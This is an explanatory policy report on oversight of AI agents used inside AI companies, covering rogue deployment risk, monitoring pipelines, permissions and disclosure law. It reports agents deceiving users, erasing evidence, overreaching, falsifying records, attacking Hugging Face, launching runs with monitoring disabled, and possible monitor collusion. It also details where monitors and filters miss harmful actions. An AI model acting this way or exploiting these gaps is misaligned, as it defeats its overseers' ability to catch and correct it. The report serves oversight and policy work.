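According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. A few extra agents on a busy cluster might have gone unnoticed for a while, but a proper search would have uncovered thousands.

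METR based its view of the agents' abilities on six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Starting a small rogue deployment takes few of those skills, but an agent would need all of them to protect a large one from people looking for it.

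The evidence about motive comes largely from incidents, which METR rated on separate scales for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user had allowed) and deceptiveness (which included lying to users and erasing evidence). On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived or overreached, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

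On the evidence from early 2026, an agent would most likely start a rogue deployment to get more computing power for a difficult job, which is closer to cheating than to scheming. No power grabs are known. This doesn't prove that none occurred, because a successful one would be hard to detect, but agents that are bad at stealth would probably have left traces of some failed attempts. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, so it would presumably give little weight to simulations like those of Lynch and colleagues as evidence of what agents do in practice.

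METR also had one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The companies' best models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read the equivalent of those notes. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That conclusion would no longer hold if later models could plan without writing anything down, or learned to write misleading plans.

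METR's assessment is several model generations old, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July weren't strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them, but nobody had permitted what they did together. OpenAI stopped most of them within days of tracing the activity to its own tests, which is consistent with METR's judgment about determined shutdowns. Before that, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days. The limit METR described on what agents can hide applies only once a company has begun to investigate.

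### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models in use in the summer of 2025 would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, says that the company had rated the risk from the more capable Fable 5 "very low" and had found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

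Three weeks later, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" in its risk report, The Next Web reports. The two ratings can both be right, because the July card covers models that customers can use, whereas the August report also covers internal use, including Model 2. The difference supports METR's argument that outsiders should assess a whole company at regular intervals, and not just each model when it is released to the public.

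The separate rating for research automation remained "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic is less confident in this rating than before, because models now do so well on its best task-based tests that the tests are no longer informative. These tests could support a low rating only while models still failed parts of them.

Anthropic has an interest in low risk ratings, so an increase is probably more credible than a decrease would be. METR (2026), an outside organisation, also checked some of the company's reasoning by reviewing the unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed the report again after Anthropic supplied a revised version in March. But readers can't tell from the labels "low" and "very low" whether the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

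A precise probability for loss of control would be hard to justify. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered the usual way to estimate risk, which splits a threat into steps and gives each a probability. For the misuse of AI in hacking, analysts can draw on an agreed list of steps and decades of data, but for loss of control they have no agreed list and no past catastrophe to learn from. Tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are also still immature.

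### Losing control through ordinary changes

Carlucci and colleagues say a company has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, tests or releases in time to prevent serious harm. This definition does not depend on what an agent is trying to do. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long known that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned for.

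A sandbox can lose its value through a series of reasonable exceptions. Suppose a team makes one exception for its agents most weeks, such as access to another database or outside service, and a colleague approves each for a good reason. After a year there are 40 exceptions, which can combine in 780 pairs, and some of those pairs may open a path out of the sandbox that nobody approved and no agent schemed to create.

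Carlucci and colleagues call this policy drift. To see whether published rules would prevent it, they combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports and legislation into a description of one generic company. The sources describe the technical controls in some detail, including sandboxes, lists of permitted commands and code review, but they don't identify who writes and maintains the policies these controls enforce. Code review examines one change at a time, so it can't show how far many small changes have moved the company from its original position.

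Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The published sources identify someone who can widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it. It is also unclear from these sources who can order a pause. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may well have people in these roles but not have published this, and that other analysts using the same methods would probably produce a different list.

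Some of this erosion has been observed at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review covered a shrinking share of code changes as AI increased their number. The decline didn't require a misaligned agent. It also did no visible harm, and the company doesn't train frontier models, so the case is evidence that controls weaken as the volume of work grows, but not that catastrophe follows.

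Time is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The public sources that Carlucci and colleagues used describe monitoring that may take 30 minutes to examine an agent's work, and an agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 60 actions in that time. If those actions change a few files, staff can restore the old versions. The damage is harder to undo if an agent wrongly filters a set of training data and nobody notices until a new model has trained on it for two months. Staff can correct the filter in an afternoon, but they may have to retrain the model to remove the effects. If agents running on that model have meanwhile written code across the company, staff also have to work out which code to keep.

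## Can AI monitors and tighter permissions replace human reading?

AI monitors already do almost all of the reading at Anthropic and OpenAI. At each company, the staff who look for harmful behaviour see about 50 cases a week, out of many millions of trajectories. That could be enough if the worst cases are among the 50, but neither company has published the figures that would show whether they are.

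### From the trajectory to a person's desk

An online AI monitor reads each of an agent's actions just before it runs and can block it. An offline monitor reads the agent's trajectory later, when it can see how the actions fit together but can no longer prevent them.

Offline monitoring works as a series of filters. The monitor reads the trajectories and flags the suspicious ones. Other AI models discard the flags that look harmless, then summarise and rank the rest. Staff read the highest-ranked cases, and may dismiss a case, pause the agent or narrow its permissions.

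Suppose that the agent in the data-loading job found a colleague's password in the team's chat and used it to open a folder. The monitor flags the trajectory. A second model reviews it, classifies the folder as related to the task, and gives the case a low priority. The case ranks 4,000th on that week's list, so nobody reads it, and the company is no better off than if the monitor had missed the behaviour.

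### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI described its offline monitor in March 2026. By then the monitor had run for five months and checked tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. Many of these conversations came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the system, so there were fewer real cases. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming.

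"Tens of millions" could mean anything from 10 million to just under 100 million, so a thousand alerts would be between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total. Pistillo and colleagues give the same range for the share that reached safety review at OpenAI.

The monitor found no cases at the highest level among 10 million trajectories. A monitor that never recognised scheming would also have found none, so the result is only as reassuring as this monitor is reliable. If it recognises every case, the true rate is very probably below 3 in 10 million.

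Anthropic runs both kinds of monitor. Mint reports that on the company's most-used internal platform, the online monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds. In August 2026 this monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. The offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

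Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If that is right, people read about one in every one to two million.

OpenAI's staff review at least ten times as large a share as Anthropic's but nearly the same number, since 1,000 alerts in five months is about 46 a week. The shares differ because the totals differ, and the two companies may divide their agents' work into trajectories differently.

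Neither share includes users' checks on their own agents. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists these separately, as informal monitoring during ordinary use. An engineer probably looks at far more of her agent's work than any safety reviewer does, though mostly to see whether the code is good.

### Fifty serious cases among fifty million transcripts

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is very rare. If 50 of the 50 million transcripts in a week contained something serious, and a monitor caught 40 of them but flagged 100,000 transcripts in total, the other 99,960 flags would be false alarms. The number of flags is Anthropic's, and 50 million is the low end of the estimate for its weekly transcripts. The 50 serious cases and the 40 caught are invented.

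This monitor catches 80% of serious cases and wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in 500. Yet just one flag in 2,500 is a serious case. If staff drew 50 flags at random, they could expect to find

50 × 40 / 100,000 = 0.02

serious cases a week, or about one a year. Hiring ten times as many reviewers would raise this to one every five weeks, while 40 serious cases a week came in.

Everything therefore depends on how the company ranks the flags. Suppose that it adds an AI filter that keeps 90% of the serious cases and discards 95% of the harmless ones, and then repeats the step with a second and a third filter of the same quality:

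| Stage | Harmless flags left | Serious cases left | Serious cases in 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's flags | 99,960 | 40 | 0.02 |
| After one filter | 4,998 | 36 | 0.4 |
| After two filters | 250 | 32 | 6 |
| After three filters | 12 | 29 | 29 |

After three filters, only about 41 flags are left, so staff can read them all. They see 29 of the week's 50 serious cases, compared with almost none when they drew flags at random. So a quota of 50 readings a week isn't unreasonable in itself, even for 50 million transcripts.

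But the figures in the table depend on the filters making mistakes independently. If the three filters are copies of one model reading the same summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second and third only repeat the first one's verdicts, 5,034 flags remain, and staff are back to finding one serious case about every three weeks. The filters also dismiss 11 serious cases that the monitor had caught. Those 11 are harder to learn from than the ten the monitor missed, because the company's records will show that an AI reviewer checked them and found nothing wrong.

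### A backlog of 5,000 flags

The quota could fail if many agents misbehave at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, staff would need 100 weeks to read them, and the agents might cause more flags in the meantime.

The example does not distinguish between the flags a monitor raises and the cases that reach human reviewers. Anthropic's monitor produces about 5,000 flags in eight hours of an ordinary week, and automated filters remove nearly all of them. A backlog would form only if 5,000 cases got through the filters to the reviewers. That could happen in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where about 700 agents took part and few of their trajectories would have looked harmless.

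Staff can also stop the agents before reading all 5,000 trajectories. If the first ten all come from the same test, they can shut the test down and read the rest later. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident. The reading can't wait long, because someone has to find out which outside systems the agents entered and which credentials they took. Fifty people each reading ten trajectories a day would take two weeks to read 5,000.

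A company that falls behind on reviewing flags may also let AI systems act on them, by stopping jobs or withdrawing access. Pistillo and colleagues regard this as a further step in handing control to agents. It is probably one of the safer steps, because a job stopped by mistake can usually start again the next morning. Pausing every flagged run would affect only one or two transcripts in a thousand, but somebody would then have to decide which of the 100,000 paused runs may continue.

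### What the published tests leave out

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined what the companies have published about how well these pipelines work. Its paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that both companies test whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take.

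A flag is only the first step. The chance that the company detects a harmful trajectory is a product of four shares:

D = c × m × f × h

Here c is the share of agents' work that the monitor covers, m the share of harmful trajectories it flags, f the share of those flags that pass through the filters to a person, and h the share that the person recognises as harmful. If the monitor covers 95% of the work and flags 80% of harmful trajectories, three filters together pass on 73% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them, then 44% of harmful trajectories are caught. More than half are missed, even though no stage performs badly.

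Anthropic has published m for its synthetic attacks but, as GovAI points out, not how many of those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person, so f is unknown. Nobody has published h. In the example, outsiders know about the 40 cases out of 50 but can't tell whether 29 of them or none reached a reviewer.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, as well as some they had not reported. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees catch only the obvious cases. That is a sound objection to the evidence from reported cases, but GovAI gives too little weight to the unreported ones, which mean that the monitor notices things users overlook. The monitor's detection rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how many cases both it and the employees missed.

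Outsiders have also tested some monitors. Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into real trajectories to see which ones Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex auto-review, would miss. These tools decide whether an agent may act without asking its user, so the tests measure something like m for online monitoring but don't cover the offline filters or the people behind them.

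GovAI recommends that companies report coverage for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, the share that the reviewer then escalates, and the time from attack to detection. Anyone could calculate D from these numbers. GovAI adds that the attacks must resemble real ones, which may be its hardest recommendation to meet because companies have few cases of deliberate sabotage to copy. A monitor could catch 95% of the attacks its developers thought of and still do poorly against attacks they didn't think of.

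As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. Publishing these accounts allows critics to find gaps in them. For other developers, all four shares are unknown.

### Where monitors don't look, or look too late

Both companies say they monitor nearly everything, but Anthropic limits this claim to its most-used platform and OpenAI to "most" deployment settings, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Which activity goes unmonitored matters more than how much. OpenAI's July cyber tests, which ended in the attack on Hugging Face, ran without AI monitors. If such tests were only 1% of a company's agent activity, the company could truthfully report 99% coverage while leaving out the agents most likely to break into computer systems.

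*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi on Anthropic's August risk report, lists a disclosure that agents with access to sensitive resources had worked unmonitored and unrestricted. Thezvi also doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because it found its own test incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records. Anthropic can reply that it has since extended its monitoring, but the episode shows that a company can wrongly believe for months that its monitoring covers its agents.

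Some agents have also launched deployments with monitoring disabled when it should have been on, according to an OpenAI report (updated in October 2026) cited by Pistillo and colleagues. The disabled monitoring can't catch this, so the company has to detect it another way, such as by comparing a list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones.

Delay is another weakness of AI monitors. OpenAI's monitor reportedly reads a conversation within 30 minutes of its end, which is quick for a ten-minute job. But the data-loading run lasted 53 hours, so a monitor that ran only at the end would read the first action more than two days after it happened. OpenAI's newer monitor for its long-horizon model avoids this delay by reading the record during the run.

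Human review adds further delay. Anthropic says that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. In the data-loading job, the engineer's colleague merged the code on Wednesday afternoon. If a reviewer opened the trajectory the following Tuesday, everyone who trains a model with that program would already have been running the new code for six days. Even when a run is flagged quickly, the response can still be slow. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a run that a person was already reviewing.

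### A monitor with the same blind spots

The monitor and the agent are often closely related models. Companies have good reason to use their best models for monitoring, because a weaker model might not follow what a stronger one is doing. But models with similar training may make similar mistakes. If the agent mistakes a real system for a simulation in which it is allowed to attack anything it finds, the monitor may make the same mistake from the same evidence. Pistillo and colleagues mention a more troubling possibility, that a monitor could collude with the agents it oversees. They cite research on this risk but give no case of it from a company's own systems.

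Shared blind spots weaken one of the better arguments for monitoring. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about a catastrophic action many times before it succeeded once, so a monitor would catch it at least once. If the chances of detection are independent, a monitor with only a 30% chance of noticing each occasion has a 97% chance of noticing at least one of ten.

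If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the monitor can't recognise this kind of plan at all, the figure drops to 87%, and even a thousand occasions wouldn't raise it above 90%. The obvious remedy is to add a monitor from another model family, or an older model from before the suspected fault arose. The added monitor can be weaker overall and still help if it fails on different cases.

thezvi raises another objection, which concerns people more than monitors. The companies already see a great deal of misbehaviour that they tolerate, such as agents that go beyond their instructions to finish a job. A flag that shows an agent overreaching is therefore nothing unusual, and the one that belongs to a serious plan may look much like the rest. In that case the monitor would have caught the agent and nobody would have understood what it had caught.

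Outside testing by METR in early 2026 found that people could disable or fool the companies' monitors, but that the models of the time would probably have been caught if they had tried to do the same.

### What monitoring costs

Every check uses computing power, because the monitor has to read what the agent wrote. Policy researchers Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give an example from a related system in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for violations of its usage policy in real time, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looks risky.

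The expensive second model checks only what the light check passes on, so if the light check misses a fifth of harmful outputs, the two together will miss at least a fifth, however good the second model is. Agents' work is also harder to screen this way than single answers, because the harm may lie in a sequence of steps that each look ordinary.

Srikumar and Nguyen are mainly concerned with firms such as banks, which buy agents and have much less monitoring than the AI companies do. They think it would be impractical for a bank to store and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use while its agents sign up new clients. Different suppliers also hold parts of the record and don't share them. When a monitor flags a decision about a client's credit history, the reviewer needs to know enough about lending to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one.

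They recommend that firms match monitoring to risk, with little for an agent that summarises meetings and a lot for one that checks loan applications. They say engineering budgets currently determine how much monitoring agents get. The advice is sensible for most firms, but an agent's risk depends on what it can access as well as on its task. A meeting-notes agent with a login to the customer database needs a lot of monitoring, and a firm that considered only the agent's task would give it little.

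### Limits that need no reader

A company can also restrict what its agents are able to do, which protects it even if nobody reads the trajectory. Online blocking is the type of monitoring closest to this. However, Pistillo and colleagues observe that blocking monitors usually stop a single action, after which the agent can look for another way to reach the same goal. These monitors also stop only what someone has defined as risky, and users can make exceptions. The companies caution that such classifiers "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

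A stricter setting would catch more but slow the agents down. Anthropic's billion decisions in August work out at about 45 per agent-hour, so an agent that ran for two days would make around 2,200. If the monitor blocks one decision in 47,000, only about one in 20 of these two-day runs would be blocked at all. If it blocked 50 times as many decisions, the average run would be blocked two or three times. Each block during the night could stop the agent's work until someone arrives in the morning.

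Narrow permissions don't require a judgement about each action. The data-loading agent needs one code repository, the team's documents and chat, and a small part of the cluster. If its credentials give it access to nothing else, it can't delete the customer database, whether by mistake, as a shortcut or on an attacker's instructions. A narrow token would have protected PocketOS in April, even though nobody there expected an agent to go looking for a token.

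Srikumar and Nguyen are only partly right that constraints assume a company can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures it can't predict. Writing a narrow permission requires predicting what the task needs, which is much easier than predicting everything that could go wrong. But nobody predicts it perfectly. Suppose the agent needs three further permissions during its 53-hour run. If a colleague grants two of them within 20 minutes, but the third request arrives at eight in the evening and waits until morning, the agent loses nearly 14 hours. After a few such nights, a team is likely to grant broad access in advance. Permissions that expire when the run ends would make this less risky, because the broad access would last days rather than years.

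An agent can also have its own account. In the data-loading job, the agent worked under the engineer's account, so the company can't tell its actions from hers in the system's logs or shut it out without shutting her out too. With a separate account for each agent, the company can see which one opened a folder, give it fewer rights than its user, and switch off that agent alone. For 30,000 agents, software would have to create and delete these accounts automatically, and any account it failed to delete would leave one more credential for another agent to find.

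Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that permissions can't prevent. A storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, and a team can release a change to one machine before releasing it to a thousand. These measures require extra storage and some waiting, and they help only if somebody notices the mistake soon enough. OpenAI took about two months to learn that its agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal, and a 30-day hold would have expired by then. A sent email or a publicly posted password can't be recalled, so a company still needs to block those actions or require a person's approval.

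A spending cap limits how much agents can do before someone has to approve more. It hardly affects a small job but quickly stops a very large group of agents. At $22.50 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, $1,000 pays for three agents to work for almost 15 hours each, but a thousand agents would use it up in less than three minutes. The cap has to apply to the whole group, because if 700 agents can coordinate and each has $1,000, they can spend $700,000 together. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about computing power for experiments, which they consider especially important to measure. They propose counting how much a group of agents able to coordinate can use without human approval.

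Tighter permissions slow AI research the most, because progress there depends on running many experiments. An agent that has to ask before each large experiment will spend much of its time waiting, and a company racing its competitors will want to raise the cap on what the agent can run without asking.

These limits don't help much when an agent can do harm through the work it was assigned. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models and works on their alignment. A company can restrict the first quite tightly, but the second needs access to training and evaluation to do its job, and permission to change training data allows bad changes as well as good ones. The agent in the data-loading job is somewhere between the two, since it was allowed to alter code that every training run depends on. A person or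 an AI monitor still has to judge the content of such agents' work.

### Fewer firms plan to drop human approval

Ordinary firms face a smaller version of the same decision when they choose whether an agent may change a live system without a person's approval once automated tests pass. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let agents do this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%.

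Just 32% already allowed it in August, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

There are reasons to doubt that firms changed their minds quickly enough to explain a 19-point fall in one month. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members, who chose to take part. Of the 140 people who answered in August, about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points, before any bias from self-selection. More of the August respondents also had the final say over AI purchases than in July. However, Plumb shows that the figure fell among people with the final say too, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that a real shift took place in the surveyed organisations.

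The decline is less convincing because, in the same survey, the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Firms seldom adopt software that fast, so the August respondents probably differed from the July ones in more than their job titles. The decline may be real, but establishing it would require surveying the same firms twice.

The August answers are more useful on their own. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the previous 12 months and then caused a failure that customers noticed. One failure in a year may be a good record for a firm with hundreds of such features, but it is a reason not to rely on the tests alone. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% tools for observing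 systems in live use, and 21% automated evaluation.

Having a person approve agents' changes also takes less work at these firms than it would at an AI company. If twelve agents each propose two changes a day, one employee can manage the 24 approvals. At the same rate, 30,000 agents would need 60,000 approvals a day.

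## What must companies disclose about agents they use internally?

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that apply to AI models used inside the companies that build them. None requires a company to report how many agents it runs, how long they run or what share of their work people check. Companies published the existing figures on these points voluntarily.

### California's SB 53

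California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that runs purchased agents has no duties under it.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report required with each new model doesn't apply to a model kept inside the company, as Kwon and Casper explain. Three other duties do cover internal use. The company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It must send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another schedule set in writing, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. It must also report critical safety incidents and state whether they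 involved internal use.

Few of the incidents of 2026 clearly qualify. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the bar high, because the law covers only deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers a category the article omits, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that tried to falsify their records during the attack on Hugging Face might fall into this category, but OpenAI would first judge whether the risk had materially increased.

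A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A deadline that runs from discovery can't help with an incident nobody has noticed. OpenAI's responders traced unauthorised activity to the ExploitGym test on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If that discovery had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the agents got in. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June.

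The public sees little of these disclosures. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The summaries of internal risk are also confidential.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large companies must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. An on-call responder who disagreed with the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue could probably have used that channel.

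### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. They must also register with the state, so officials will know which companies to ask for information, though not which internal models those companies have. The Act lacks California's protections for employees and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

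Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which CalMatters describes as similar to California's, but the details may still differ. California's and New York's laws share most of their provisions on internal use, yet an incident deadline in one is five times as long as in the other.

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption wouldn't cover an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models.

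It is less certain whether the Act's duties apply to the underlying model, because the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places one on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. However, the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research agents fit this description, but a regulator could reply that agents which write the training code for the next product are essential to that product.

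The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must manage risk throughout a model's life and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that signatories' model reports must describe how the model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This requirement comes closest to a required account of what internal agents do.

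Kwon and Casper write that companies must submit these model reports only for models placed on the market, so regulators would mostly receive a high-level framework for an internal model. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, under which an internal model can count as placed on the market and so should need the full report.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Reporting on internal use | Deadline for incidents | Recipient |
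|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Risk summaries every three months, or on another written schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Risk summaries every three months | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
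| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | Framework, plus a model report if the model counts as placed on the market | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office |

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight rather than disclosure, and it covers different agents. It applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. High-risk uses at work include recruiting, promoting and dismissing people, monitoring their performance, and allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure also count as high-risk uses.

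Agents that screen job applications or assess borrowers for a bank are therefore normally covered. The data-loading agent isn't, and neither are most agents that write code or do AI research. But an agent that ranked the company's engineers for promotion by the code they merged would be covered.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A person doesn't have to approve each decision, so supervision "on the loop" can be enough.

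Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. In Anthropic's study, testers could refuse every dangerous command they were shown, but only 13.6% did. An employer could give its staff an equally clear stop button and get similarly poor results. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such oversight is "effective".

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs, generally for at least six months. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) notes that they can otherwise organise the oversight as they like. Anthropic's January incident came to light after about seven months, so a company that kept similar records for only six could have lost the evidence.

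These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents in December 2027 will complete tasks ten times as long as in December 2026.

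### Have newer laws closed the gaps?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these rules, one of which is scope. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear how much use would count. Ten researchers trying a model for a month might not be enough.

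The rules also leave a gap because internal models change continuously, while the rules rely on fixed dates or on the company's own view of what matters. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then adjusts its training and connects new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. The EU's Code ties new assessments to changes in the model, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

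California and New York receive summaries from companies but not the test data behind them, and have no independent way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives.

California has begun to address the last gap. SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. It doesn't take effect until 1 January, and the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary, so companies can decline an assessment.

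Proposals published in November by an expert panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened would go much further. The panel recommended mandatory independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The meaning of "extensively" would then matter much less. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel would also shorten the incident-reporting deadline to 48 hours, widen the range of reportable incidents, and make companies disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. None of this is law yet, and California's legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

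California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office had served a subpoena in October, so the state can already obtain such facts, but only after something has gone wrong. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

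The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state is also seeking court orders and repayment of profits, which could cost OpenAI far more.

### Apollo's measures

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want companies to report how well their oversight works. They propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, write a reporting standard. Companies could then report confidentially to the government, publish the figures in the reports that state laws already require, or do both.

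The first measure is a miss rate, the share of planted flaws that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It would test the whole chain of review, including the filters between the monitors and the reviewers.

The miss rate depends on which flaws the company plants. Suppose its staff and monitors catch 95% of obvious flaws and 30% of subtle ones. If half of the planted flaws are obvious, the miss rate is 37.5%. If nine in ten are obvious, it falls to 11.5%, although the company is no safer. A regulator could prevent companies from lowering their miss rate this way by having an outsider choose the flaws.

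The second measure is the time from an agent's action to the repair, divided into action to flag, flag to review, and review to repair. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, review to repair took almost 90% of the total time, so a faster monitor would have helped very little. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in these times as a warning that reviewers can't keep up.

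A company could shorten its average time by making its monitor less sensitive, so that only obvious cases reach reviewers. It could also let AI systems close most flags, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want flags closed by AI reported separately. The average also depends on what counts as a "repair". OpenAI repaired its package store in July, but agents were back on the internet three days later. The average excludes incidents that nobody flags.

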